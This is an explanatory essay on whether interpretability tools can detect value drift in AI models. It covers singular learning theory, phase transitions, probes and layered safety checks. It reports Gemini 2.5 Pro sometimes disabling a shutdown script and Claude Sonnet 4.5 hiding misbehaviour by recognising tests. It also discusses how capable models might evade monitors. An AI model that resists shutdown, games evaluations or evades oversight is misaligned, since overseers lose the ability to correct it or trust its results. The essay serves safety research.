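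Soares is sceptical about all three conditions. But only the first is about reading a system. The other two are about changing its goal, as Wentworth hopes to do, so developers who wanted only a warning could manage without them. Soares would presumably reply that someone would still have to fix the problem after the warning, and quickly.

Despite his doubts, he enthusiastically endorses interpretability research and thinks humanity should put more effort into it. He expects it to make some other plan more effective rather than to be the plan itself. He complains that most researchers seem to be working towards more modest targets, and that they could make steady progress on those and still be unable to understand and reshape the first highly capable systems in time. He also half expects developers to use interpretability to make AI more capable long before it is good enough to deal with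 the problems he worries about.

### Concepts that other minds might share

The brain-scanning argument depends on a more capable mind thinking in concepts that its observers can't recognise. Wentworth suspects instead that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, an idea he calls the natural abstractions hypothesis. For example, anyone predicting a gas's effects at a distance would do better to learn its pressure and temperature than to track every molecule, because those two quantities summarise most of what matters. If he is right, people who understood why could hope to find useful concepts even in an alien mind. Researchers have since begun to measure how far separately trained networks converge on similar representations.

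Soares regards this as one of the few proposals that address the real difficulty, because it aims to identify an AI's concepts in a way that survives a change of ontology. He doesn't expect it to succeed. He considers its success slightly less likely than interpretability advancing so far that people could understand and aim one of the first highly capable AIs, which he also thinks is very unlikely. One of his readers, even more pessimistic, argued that people would need to know the format in which a mind stores its concepts as well as which concepts it contains, and that there may be a very long list of equally natural formats.

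Even if the hypothesis is right, it helps inspectors find an AI's concepts more than its goals. Facial expressions and written words may both be natural concepts that any capable system would learn. An inspector could find both in the picture-making system and still not know which one its goal refers to. Some concepts may also be harder to find. Soares contrasts diamond, which is carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice, with truthfulness, which depends on what the AI communicated, what its operators believe, and which ways of explaining unfamiliar ideas count as manipulation. The concepts developers most want an AI to care about seem closer to truthfulness.

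In 2019 Hubinger described a conjecture, which he credited to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, about how interpretability changes as networks become more capable. Very simple networks are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder because their concepts are half-formed and confused. As networks approach human ability, they become easier to understand again because their concepts are clearer and more like our own. Beyond human ability, their concepts become increasingly alien, and interpretability gets harder again. If the conjecture is correct, interpretability tools could improve with each generation of models for years and then fail on the next one.

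### Whether the change would be sudden, and whether anyone would see it coming

Other critics accept that an AI's concepts may change a great deal but doubt that they would change too quickly for the tools to keep up. Researchers could then refit their probes after each small change. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope rejects the main evidence for sudden change. He argues that human abilities grew rapidly because evolution had been extremely inefficient. Very little of what one generation learned could reach the next, and progress became vastly faster once culture removed that bottleneck. He thinks this fully explains the human case and gives no reason to expect sudden gains in general.

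Byrnes thinks Pope focuses too much on how people pass on ideas and too little on how they judge ideas and build on the good ones. An AI that could do all these things might go far beyond existing human knowledge, even though today's models already absorb ideas from huge amounts of text. This makes the human case more relevant than Pope allows, although it doesn't show how quickly such a change would happen.

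Gradual change would help with probes that only go out of date, and researchers have measured how fast some of them do. It would help much less when a concept splits. Even if the picture-making system came to distinguish a smile from the word "HAPPY" slowly, someone refitting the probe would still need to know how the system's goal applied to the mixed pictures.

In *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming* (2022), Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda question a different assumption, that a transition would take people by surprise. They suggest that abilities that seem to appear suddenly may have been improving smoothly on some finer measure. Suppose a task requires ten correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right half the time completes the task about 0.1% of the time. At 80% per step it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60%. A test that recorded only completed tasks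 would show almost nothing and then a leap, even if accuracy on single steps had improved steadily.

Their argument addresses the claim that humans will notice too late to step in. It leaves open whether the tools would still work after the transition. A forecast that a model is about to become much better at planning doesn't show what it will plan for, but developers could use the forecast to decide when to stop training and take a last careful reading of the model's goals.

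### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, replied to Soares that the reporter doesn't have to be a separate AI that decodes an alien mind from outside. His researchers usually consider a single training step, assume they have a good reporter before it, and ask how to find a good one after it. Since the reporter changes along with the model, it never has to make sense of an unfamiliar mind all at once.

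Christiano accepts that some capabilities may come from elsewhere. A model might run its own searches or reason about how to think better. Patterns of thought might also gain influence inside it because they are good at gaining influence, without the model having predicted that they would be useful. He considers these real problems but thinks the methods needed to align ordinary training would apply to many of them.

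He hopes that an aligned model, when choosing new ways of thinking for itself, would choose ones that kept it aligned. He uses Soares's own example to explain this. If humans had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, then to the extent that they deliberately shaped their culture, they would have shaped it to produce more human DNA. On this view, people had never adopted evolution's objective, so culture didn't pull them away from it.

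This denies Soares's premise that alignment won't keep up with capabilities gained outside training. But it depends on the model already having good goals, so it offers no protection if the last reading before the transition was wrong. Christiano also admits that a well-meaning model could adopt a new technique with alignment problems it hadn't anticipated, just as people who want humanity to flourish might build an AI that wants paperclips. He thinks people should try to set such a model up for success, as they would for future humans who may run into alignment problems. He doesn't think AI fundamentally changes the situation, because it would speed up the solutions as well as the problems.

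Christiano also objects more generally that Soares hasn't described the failure concretely enough to test. He asks what computation the AI would be running and why a reporter would lose track of it. He sees no decisive obstacle in the concrete cases he has considered. One critic replied that stating the problem precisely may be the hardest part, so researchers who work only on failures they can describe may never reach the one that matters. Christiano answered that he would take this more seriously if researchers had watched many promising approaches fail for the same obscure reason. He said that existing approaches have so far failed for reasons people can describe.

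Christiano also thinks that researchers can learn a lot from systems that aren't yet dangerous. If a safety method relies on understanding a model's internals, they can check whether they understand the internals of current models, and they can favour methods that have no particular reason to break just as models become dangerous. Soares doesn't expect such checks to settle much, because he doesn't think his view predicts much more advance evidence than people already have. Tools that kept working through smaller changes in today's models would therefore do more to reassure Christiano than to change Soares's mind.

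## The case for monitoring the training process for internal reorganization

Interpretability tools may stop working when a network reorganizes, so developers would at least want to know when that is happening. Developmental interpretability studies how a network's internal structure forms during training and tries to detect when that structure changes most. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) compares this to developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by following its growth from the embryo. It proposes following a network from checkpoint to checkpoint and explaining one transition at a time, instead of trying to understand the finished network all at once. An undated overview, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, estimates that this small field has the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers.

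With a detector of transitions, evaluators would know when to test a model and which of its weights to examine. Hoogland and colleagues write that, in the best case, developers could prevent a bad value or a dangerous ability from forming, or abort the training run when they saw it happening. John Wentworth, who proposed retargeting the search, replied that they were understating their case. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so people watching from outside can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to respond, but that kind of extrapolation fails at transitions.

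On this argument, detecting a transition is useful even if nobody can interpret what has formed. Developers who knew something large had changed since last week's checkpoint could pause training, repeat their tests and refit their probes before continuing. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, makes a similar point by comparing inspecting a finished model to performing an autopsy, which can find the cause of death but comes too late to prevent it.

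All this assumes that important changes happen in transitions and that developers can detect those transitions with a measurement. The proposed measurement comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe.

### Counting the solutions that work almost as well

Many different settings of a network's weights can compute the same function. For example, a network with only two weights, a and b, might multiply its input by a and then by b. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both multiply the input by 6, as does any other pair whose product is 6. Statisticians call a model with this kind of redundancy singular. The number of weights is a poor guide to how complex such a model's solution is, because the weights can change in many ways without changing what the model computes.

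Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, measure complexity by how precisely the weights have to be set. They start from weights w* at a local minimum of the loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces. They then consider all the nearby settings whose loss is less than ε higher. If V(ε) is the volume that these settings fill, then in the simplest case, for small ε,

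V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. (Sometimes the formula has an extra logarithmic factor, but the definition of λ is the same.)

If the loss is w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, the area of weight settings with loss below ε is proportional to ε, so the exponent, which is the LLC, is 1. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and the area is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. When the tolerance ε becomes 10,000 times stricter, the first area shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and the second by a factor of only 10. The second solution is simpler in the sense that its weights can vary much more before the loss exceeds the tolerance. For an ordinary bowl with d weights, the LLC is d/2, and redundancy makes it smaller, often much smaller. The LLC is roughly the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

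### When a more complex solution takes over

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, which doesn't settle on one network. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, which depends on how well that setting fits the data so far. To compare two groups of similar settings, one calculates the free energy of each:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example at the best setting in the group, and log is the natural logarithm. The group with the lower free energy has the higher probability. The nL term penalizes errors, and the λ log n term penalizes complexity. Since n grows much faster than log n, accuracy eventually outweighs simplicity, but a simpler, less accurate solution can remain more probable for a long time.

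Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but an LLC 20 higher.

| Training examples | B's advantage in accuracy (0.01 × n) | B's penalty for complexity (20 × log n) | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 170 | A |
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | Neither |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | B |

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the switch comes when n / log n equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. In the example, that ratio is 20 / 0.01 = 2,000, so n is about 19,800.

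The switch is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. According to the formula, A is about 1,100 times as probable as B at 19,000 examples, and B is about 57,000 times as probable as A at 21,000. Between those points, neither solution changes and the data arrive at a steady rate. This is a phase transition in the theory's sense, and it resembles those in physics, where a small change in temperature can turn water to ice. However, the formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of each solution's probability before any data arrived. Elliott and colleagues note that a different starting probability could delay or eliminate the switch.

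### Estimating the LLC of a real network

Nobody can measure a volume in millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights and seeing how much the loss rises:

1. Start from the trained weights, w*.
2. Take many small steps. Each one combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards w*, and some random noise.
3. Average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply the result by n / log n.

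With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086. If the disturbance raises the average loss by 0.02, the estimated LLC is about 21.7. A simple solution has a low estimate because the disturbance raises its loss only a little. Each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so the method is practical for large networks. The estimate also depends on choices such as the strength of the pull towards w*.

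Lau and colleagues found the method accurate on simplified networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which theory gives the true LLC. They also applied it to ResNet18, a standard image classifier. Training ResNet18 with larger steps or smaller batches of images produced a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. Most of these networks had almost no error on their training images, so no one could have distinguished them by training loss.

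### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues then used the LLC to look for stages in the training of two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. One had about 3 million parameters and learned to predict text. The other had about 50,000 and learned to infer a linear relationship from a few examples and apply it to a new case. They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints and treated the points where it stopped rising or falling as boundaries between stages. Many of these boundaries did not show up in the loss.

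*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) summarizes five stages in the language model's training. The model first learned common pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words), then longer patterns, some with gaps. In the third stage it began to form components that look back at the previous token, and in the fourth it began to form induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Nobody had determined what mainly changed in the fifth.

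The smaller network first gave nearly the same answer to everything, which is the best guess for a model that ignores its examples, and then learned to use the examples. Its LLC then fell during two further stages, as parts of the network collapsed into simpler forms. A network can therefore reorganize without gaining an ability, and someone who tracked only its performance could miss the change. The researchers could not explain why the language model's LLC also fell during its third stage.

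The LLC revealed the boundaries between stages without any information about what the model was learning, which is encouraging for detecting unknown changes. But the researchers described the stages using separate measurements, which they designed because they already knew about word pairs and induction heads. They would have had no such measurements for an unfamiliar value.

There is also a mathematical gap, because the definition of the LLC assumes the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't. The researchers acknowledged this. Their working hypothesis was that the network is at a local minimum for some part of the data, and that the estimate is sensitive to that part. They trusted the boundaries mainly because many other measurements changed at the same times.

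### From whole networks to single components

A single number for the whole network can show that something changed but not where. A refined LLC narrows the location by disturbing only some of the weights and holding the others fixed. Elliott and colleagues describe 2025 work by Wang and others that applied this to a transformer's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The method detected the heads taking on different roles during training. An inspector who knew which heads had just changed would have far less of the network to examine.

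The refined LLC also depends on the data, so researchers can study how it would change with slightly more of one kind of text. Baker and others (2025) call these responses susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet (2026) propose using them to choose training data that encourages some structures over others, a technique they call patterning. If developers used the same measurement both to shape the model and to monitor it, they would risk the problem Yudkowsky described, in which training removes the signs of a fault but leaves the fault in place.

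Timaeus, a research organization that began pursuing this agenda in October 2023, said in its first progress report that it had been unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's main quantities at sufficient scale, or whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models. In its review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its key techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had removed its main concerns about tractability. But someone would still have to work out what each transition in such a model had produced, as researchers did by hand for the 3-million-parameter model.

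### A mouse that preferred the corner

The most direct evidence about goals comes from reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's formula to this setting by replacing loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They then trained agents to play a mouse looking for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

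The agents typically went through three stages:

| What the agent does | Average LLC |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| Heads for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 agents, and the estimates for the later stages varied considerably. At each transition, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose, as the theory predicts. With some settings, such as a weaker preference for quick rewards, agents skipped stages and went straight from moving at random to finding the cheese. During the last stage, the LLC gradually fell while the agents' behaviour hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to training settling on simpler representations of the same policy.

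An agent stopped in the middle stage would have had the wrong goal, like the agent that ran to the right instead of to its coin. Elliott and colleagues argue that the formula helps to explain such cases. Training can favor a simple wrong goal if the complexity it saves outweighs the reward it loses. How much reward it loses depends on how often training puts the cheese outside the corner. In the earlier example, halving the difference in loss to 0.005 would delay the switch from about 19,800 examples to about 42,600. If the cheese is always in the corner, both goals have the same loss, and no amount of training makes the agent switch to the intended goal. This fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that moving the coin in just 2% of the levels made a large difference.

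This result makes it harder to treat transitions as alarms, though, because the last transition in the experiment gave the agent a better goal. An agent that only ever saw cheese in the corner would have kept heading for the corner, with no transition to the right goal for a monitor to detect. So a transition is a reason to look at a model again, but a long period without one doesn't show that the model's goals are good.

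Elliott and colleagues also speculate that seeking resources or control might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each of many environments. If so, training could favour an agent that seeks power even where other strategies would earn more reward. They did not test this.

### How the programme could fail

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which their programme might fail:

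- **Too infrequent.** Only a small fraction of the important structures form in transitions, and the rest develop gradually.
- **Too frequent.** Some part of the network is almost always in transition, and nobody can tell which transitions matter.
- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the network, so researchers have to interpret the whole thing again each time.
- **Too isolated.** Structures form in transitions, but researchers can't combine what they learn about each one into an understanding of the final model.

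There is some evidence against transitions being too large. Networks can perform very well even when training can change them in only a few directions, and they can often lose many of their weights without much harm. Both findings suggest that changes can be fairly local. One reply to the concern that transitions are too frequent is that small ones are hard to detect, so researchers will start with the large ones and move to smaller ones as their methods improve. This would keep the number manageable, but the theory doesn't imply that dangerous changes are large, so a change in a model's values might be one of the small ones.

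Timaeus thought the strongest criticism it knew of concerned how often transitions occur, and it accepted in 2023 that nobody yet knew how common they were or whether they were a good target for alignment research. There is some independent evidence that language models develop in stages. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models first learn to predict words largely by how common they are, then rely less on this and more on which words tend to follow the previous four. At the height of the early phase, a few simple statistics of this kind accounted for 86% to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. However, the study measured the models' predictions, not their internals, and learning which words are common is very different from acquiring a value.

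Researchers also disagree about whether sudden jumps in ability are real or only reflect all-or-nothing scoring. Kendiukhov reports that some have found jumps even with continuous scores.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist who considers the programme one of the most interesting in the field, doubts that transitions should be its central object. She thinks singular learning theory could explain why networks generalize as they do whether or not transitions are common, and that this would be important enough by itself. Developers need to know when a model will extend its training correctly to new situations. With this focus, the theory would keep much of its value if transitions turned out to be rare, but it would not show developers when to pause training and inspect the model.

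### Whether these are really phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change in which state minimizes some form of energy. One reader of Timaeus's announcement pointed out that a sudden fall in a network's loss might not be a phase transition in this sense. Suppose a task needs two components, each useless without the other. While both are weak, training strengthens them slowly, because improving one helps only in proportion to the strength of the other. As they grow stronger, improving either one helps more, and the loss drops quickly. The loss curve is S-shaped, but no new solution has overtaken an old one as B overtook A. The reader suspected that induction heads form this way.

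The reply distinguishes two kinds of transition. In a Bayesian transition, probability jumps from one group of solutions to another as data accumulate. In a dynamical transition, a single training run moves quickly from one plateau to another. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for one particle, and a training run resembles a single particle. But both kinds of transition depend on how the loss varies with the weights. Chen and others (2023) therefore proposed that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one.

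If this proposal is right, the later solution should have a lower loss and a higher LLC, which researchers can check. Chen and others found this pattern in a toy network small enough that they could list its possible solutions. In 2023 the group acknowledged that nobody had established that Bayesian transitions occur in realistic networks, although it was reasonably confident that they do. The experiment on the language model with 3 million parameters didn't resolve the question because the model's loss never passed through clear plateaus.

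If the LLC reliably changes direction when a network reorganizes, developers can use it as a signal, whatever physicists would call the event. They would need the stricter theory to calculate when a transition was due, as in the case with 19,800 examples. Murfet thought the LLC tended to reveal a transition before performance did, but he didn't know whether it would do so early enough to catch a structure as it began to form.

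### Whether gradient descent follows the theory

The free energy formula compares all possible solutions at once, but gradient descent improves a single set of weights step by step. It may never reach a solution with lower free energy, or it may stay near an old one long after another has lower free energy. Kosoy considers an account of this mismatch one of two important pieces missing from the theory. The other is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from the many other singular models to which the mathematics applies equally well. She points out that ideal Bayesian learning is computationally intractable, and suggests that the theory may need a version based on a method that computers can carry out.

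Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, also calls the connection to gradient descent a central open question. He explains that for Bayesian learning, Watanabe's theorem gives the expected error on new data as approximately λ/n, so simpler solutions generalize better. But *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that the link between generalization and the local coefficient that researchers estimate in practice had so far been supported only by experiments, not by a theoretical guarantee.

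Elliott and colleagues accept that the connection is unproven and use the Bayesian theory to generate predictions they can test. It predicted that agents trained by gradient descent would move from simple, poor strategies to complex, better ones, with the LLC rising at each step, and their agents did. That is good evidence for a small grid with 14,520 possible states, where the researchers could calculate regret exactly and recognise each strategy. Developers of a large model could do neither, so they would have to trust the LLC with much less to check it against.

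## The case for treating internal readings as one fallible safeguard

A reading that nobody can fully check may still be useful if nobody relies on it alone. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, takes this view. He used to believe that looking inside models was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because faking thoughts seems much harder than faking behaviour. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) explains why he changed his mind.

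Nanda accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people who point them out tend to overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. He loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect either approach to offer that against a superintelligence without a breakthrough. He would instead build the best available collection of imperfect defences. He would include internal readings because they might catch cases that behavioural tests miss and could help with dangerous systems well short of superintelligence. He is less sure about the longer term, since large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people haven't.

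### Why internal readings are unreliable

*Methodological disaster zone*, a discussion of sparse autoencoders on Stanford's website, explains that in practice these autoencoders always lose some information because they can use only a few dictionary entries at a time. Without this restriction, an autoencoder could copy the activations without explaining them.

Even if one dictionary reproduced a system's activations exactly, another could do the same. The picture-making system from earlier has one neuron for a smile and another for the word "HAPPY". A dictionary with one entry for each can reproduce every activation exactly. So can a dictionary with a third entry for the two together, which describes a smiling "HAPPY" picture with one entry instead of two. An inspector using the larger dictionary might conclude that the system has a single concept of a happy picture, while an inspector using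 the smaller one would not.

The usual scores don't show which dictionary is right. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that they often can't even show whether an autoencoder has found something the network learned, because autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights can score about as well as those fitted to trained ones. A random network has no goals, so a good score is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured any.

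Nanda also points to the lack of a ground truth. Unless researchers planted a model's goal themselves, they have no known answer to check a tool's reading against, so they can't measure how often the tool is wrong.

Behaviour alone doesn't establish what a model's goals are either. Nanda's team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like a goal of self-preservation. But its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority, and when the researchers told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. They worked this out without access to the model's internals.

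A search for deception could also miss value drift. One reader of Nanda's post pointed out that an AI might harm people without hating them, for instance by taking away their freedom for what it considered their own good. A detector of hostile thoughts would not flag such an AI.

### What a failed search shows

Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit may be in the other 70%. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of containing such a circuit, the circuit was equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would always recognise it. Finding nothing in 30% of the model would lower the chance from 50% to 41%. Finding nothing in 90% would lower it to 9%, and in 99% to about 1%.

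Real searches are weaker evidence than this, because researchers tend to look where they expect trouble. A team might check the 1,000 features whose descriptions sound most relevant to malice and miss one that contributes to deception but has a harmless description. Barez and colleagues therefore want teams to report exactly what they searched, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

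Behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, so the survey also lists verifying that an ability is absent among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis. Mechanistic analysis can't yet do this.

### The pragmatic programme

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real aim. It starts with the simplest methods, including ones that don't use a model's internals.

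The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It reduced their reconstruction errors but couldn't tell how a given error affected their usefulness. It learned more from trying to use them. For example, it had predicted that probes built from autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but researchers who already knew what they wanted to study did better by building a dataset for that purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as a convert to probes, which he called simple and boring but effective.

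Results on proxy tasks can also be misleading. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore recommends regularly checking whether success on the task still reflects the real aim.

The main example of success comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Neither figure is the true rate, since the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test. But the intervention exposed misbehaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, without anyone needing to understand the whole model.

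### When two fallible checks are worth more than one

Suppose 100 models have drifted from their intended values, and behavioural tests miss 20 of them. If an internal check also misses 20% of drifted models, but independently of the tests, it catches 16 of those 20, and 4% get past both checks. If the internal check misses the same models as the tests, it catches none of the 20, and the two checks together still miss 20%.

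A second check is useful to the extent that it catches cases the first one misses. If the tests miss 20 drifted models, an internal check that misses half of all drifted models, independently of the tests, would leave about 10 undetected. An internal check that misses only 20 drifted models in total would be worse if the tests also missed 15 of them, because those 15 would go undetected.

Failures can coincide even when neither check affects the other, because some models are harder for both. Suppose that 80 of the 100 models are easy to catch and 20 are hard. Each check misses 5% of the easy models and 80% of the hard ones, independently within each group:

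| | Easy models | Hard models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Missed by one check | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Missed by two checks | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Missed by three checks | 0.01 | 10.24 | About 10 |

Two checks together let 13 models through, and three let 10 through. Almost all of these models are hard. Each check alone missed 20% of models, so if their misses were independent, two checks would be expected to let 4 through and three fewer than 1.

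This overlap would be difficult to discover in practice, because developers can count joint failures only among models they know to be bad, such as ones in which they planted a bad goal. If planted goals are easier to find than natural ones, the checks will seem more independent than they are. Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If two independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, developers who act on either flag will stop almost 10% of them.

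### Whether a capability jump would defeat both

In this example, a jump in capabilities could turn easy models into hard ones. If 60 of the 100 drifted models were hard instead of 20, each check would miss 50 and the two together would miss more than 38, even though neither check had changed.

A more capable model is likely to be better at recognising tests, and it may know about interpretability too. A commenter in the discussion of Nanda's post argues that a superintelligence would know about both safeguards and could reason about how to get round them. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to spread a computation across many components, or to encode information in other ways that are hard to analyse.

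A probe could also fail without any such adaptation if the activations changed. Nanda wrote that he would be "shocked" if probes could detect things with more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar data in new generations of models. Developers might not notice the failure, because a broken monitor gives the same reading as a working one that detects no problem. If the model also passed its behavioural tests, the two results would appear to confirm each other.

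However, the internal and behavioural checks don't face the same pressures. Companies work hard to train their models' outputs to seem friendly. One reader suggested that the internals of commercial models might therefore be more faithful than their outputs, by a wider margin than in research models. This would make the two checks less likely to fail together, provided that developers didn't also train against the internal monitor. Sonnet 4.5 is encouraging because an improvement in the model's abilities spoiled the behavioural test but left the internal method working. But that was an ordinary step between model generations, much smaller than the transition Soares describes.

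Developers might also be able to repair their tools. Another reader worried that any interpretation of a model would quickly become obsolete if the model kept learning while in use. The reply was that the tools would probably break only if the additional training used a sizeable fraction of the original computing power, and that developers who had the resources for that much training could also refit the tools. This doesn't cover capability gains from sources other than training. Refitting may also make the internal check depend on the behavioural one. If researchers label a probe's new training examples according to how the model behaved, behaviour that fools them will also corrupt the probe.

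Barez and colleagues recommend testing safeguards against adversaries who know exactly how they work, and designing systems to fall back on cautious responses when a monitor malfunctions. Researchers in AI control, who look for ways to use even hostile models safely, often try to ensure that a model can't do certain things, so that they depend less on detecting what it wants.

### The case for complete understanding

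Most of the models that get past both checks in the example are hard ones, and these worry supporters of complete mechanistic understanding. Barez and colleagues describe Leo Gao's 2025 account of this programme. On this view, researchers have to understand all of a model's computation to rule out hidden deception, so partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of the next generation of systems. Combining several partial tools wouldn't help if they all left the same part of the model unexplained.

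Developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei says they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see inside the model.

Gao accepts that current tools are far from good enough, and proposes to start with loose standards and tighten them as methods improve. These standards include whether people can predict a feature's activity from its description, and whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it explains. Barez and colleagues judge that this programme would be more robust to deception than the pragmatic one, but that it scales poorly to large models.

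Researchers have found it hard to tell when they have fully explained even a small neural network. In 2023, one group explained how networks trained on a type of abstract algebra worked. In 2024, another group argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third group showed that both explanations had left something out. Researchers would have far more opportunities to make this kind of mistake with a large language model.

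Readers of Nanda's post debated how complete an explanation would have to be. One suggested that developers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out anything that might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations account for something like 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they cover. A further objection was that the 99.9% might consist of a very long list of rules of thumb, each sensible by itself, whose combined effect nobody could predict.

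The two programmes also differ over what safety research should aim for. One critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complained that much of the field no longer tries to solve misalignment, and saw the pragmatic approach as another step in that direction, though a more principled one than most. The reply was that most progress comes from marginal improvements, and that many people think such improvements can substantially reduce the risk from AI. DeepMind's team doesn't rule out the ambitious programme succeeding, and it agrees that some researchers should pursue basic science. It argues only that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach than do now.

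*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* doubts that the field can pursue both aims at once. It argues that interpretability research is expensive, and that if people judge it against cheaper methods that ignore internals, only work that beats those methods on a metric will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The team's decision to put less effort into sparse autoencoders partly fits this description. But the team's earlier work on them, which wasn't tied to any such task, had taught it little about whether they gave a true picture of a model.

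## Whether trained networks contain goals that can be read

Any plan to detect value drift from the inside assumes that a trained network contains a goal someone could read. Researchers have looked for goals in small game-playing agents, whose training rewards they know exactly, and more recently in language models. They have found something each time, but whether it was a goal depends on what one is willing to count. Four tests seem reasonable:

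1. The goal is decodable. Researchers can tell from the activations or the weights what the system is steering towards.
2. It is causally effective. If they change it, the system pursues something else.
3. It is stable. The same reading means the same thing in another maze, game or conversation.
4. It is predictive. Someone who knows the reading can say what the system will do in a situation nobody has tried.

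A candidate can pass some of these tests without being a goal. An agent that solves mazes has to represent the walls, so a probe could probably find them, and erasing a wall from the agent's activations would change its route, even though the agent isn't steering towards walls. The causal test therefore has to check whether changing the candidate makes the system pursue something different while still perceiving its situation correctly.

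### The maze network and its cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million parameters. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

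The agent's choice is partly predictable. The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Using only three distances, they correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One useful predictor was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps between the two. The agent seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

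A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the activations were high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the agent's moves, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often made the agent go to the matching part of the maze and ignore the real cheese.

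This looks like a small-scale version of the retargeting Wentworth proposed, but it worked only partly. The agent was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Subtracting a direction associated with cheese made the agent seek cheese less, but adding the direction didn't make it seek cheese more.

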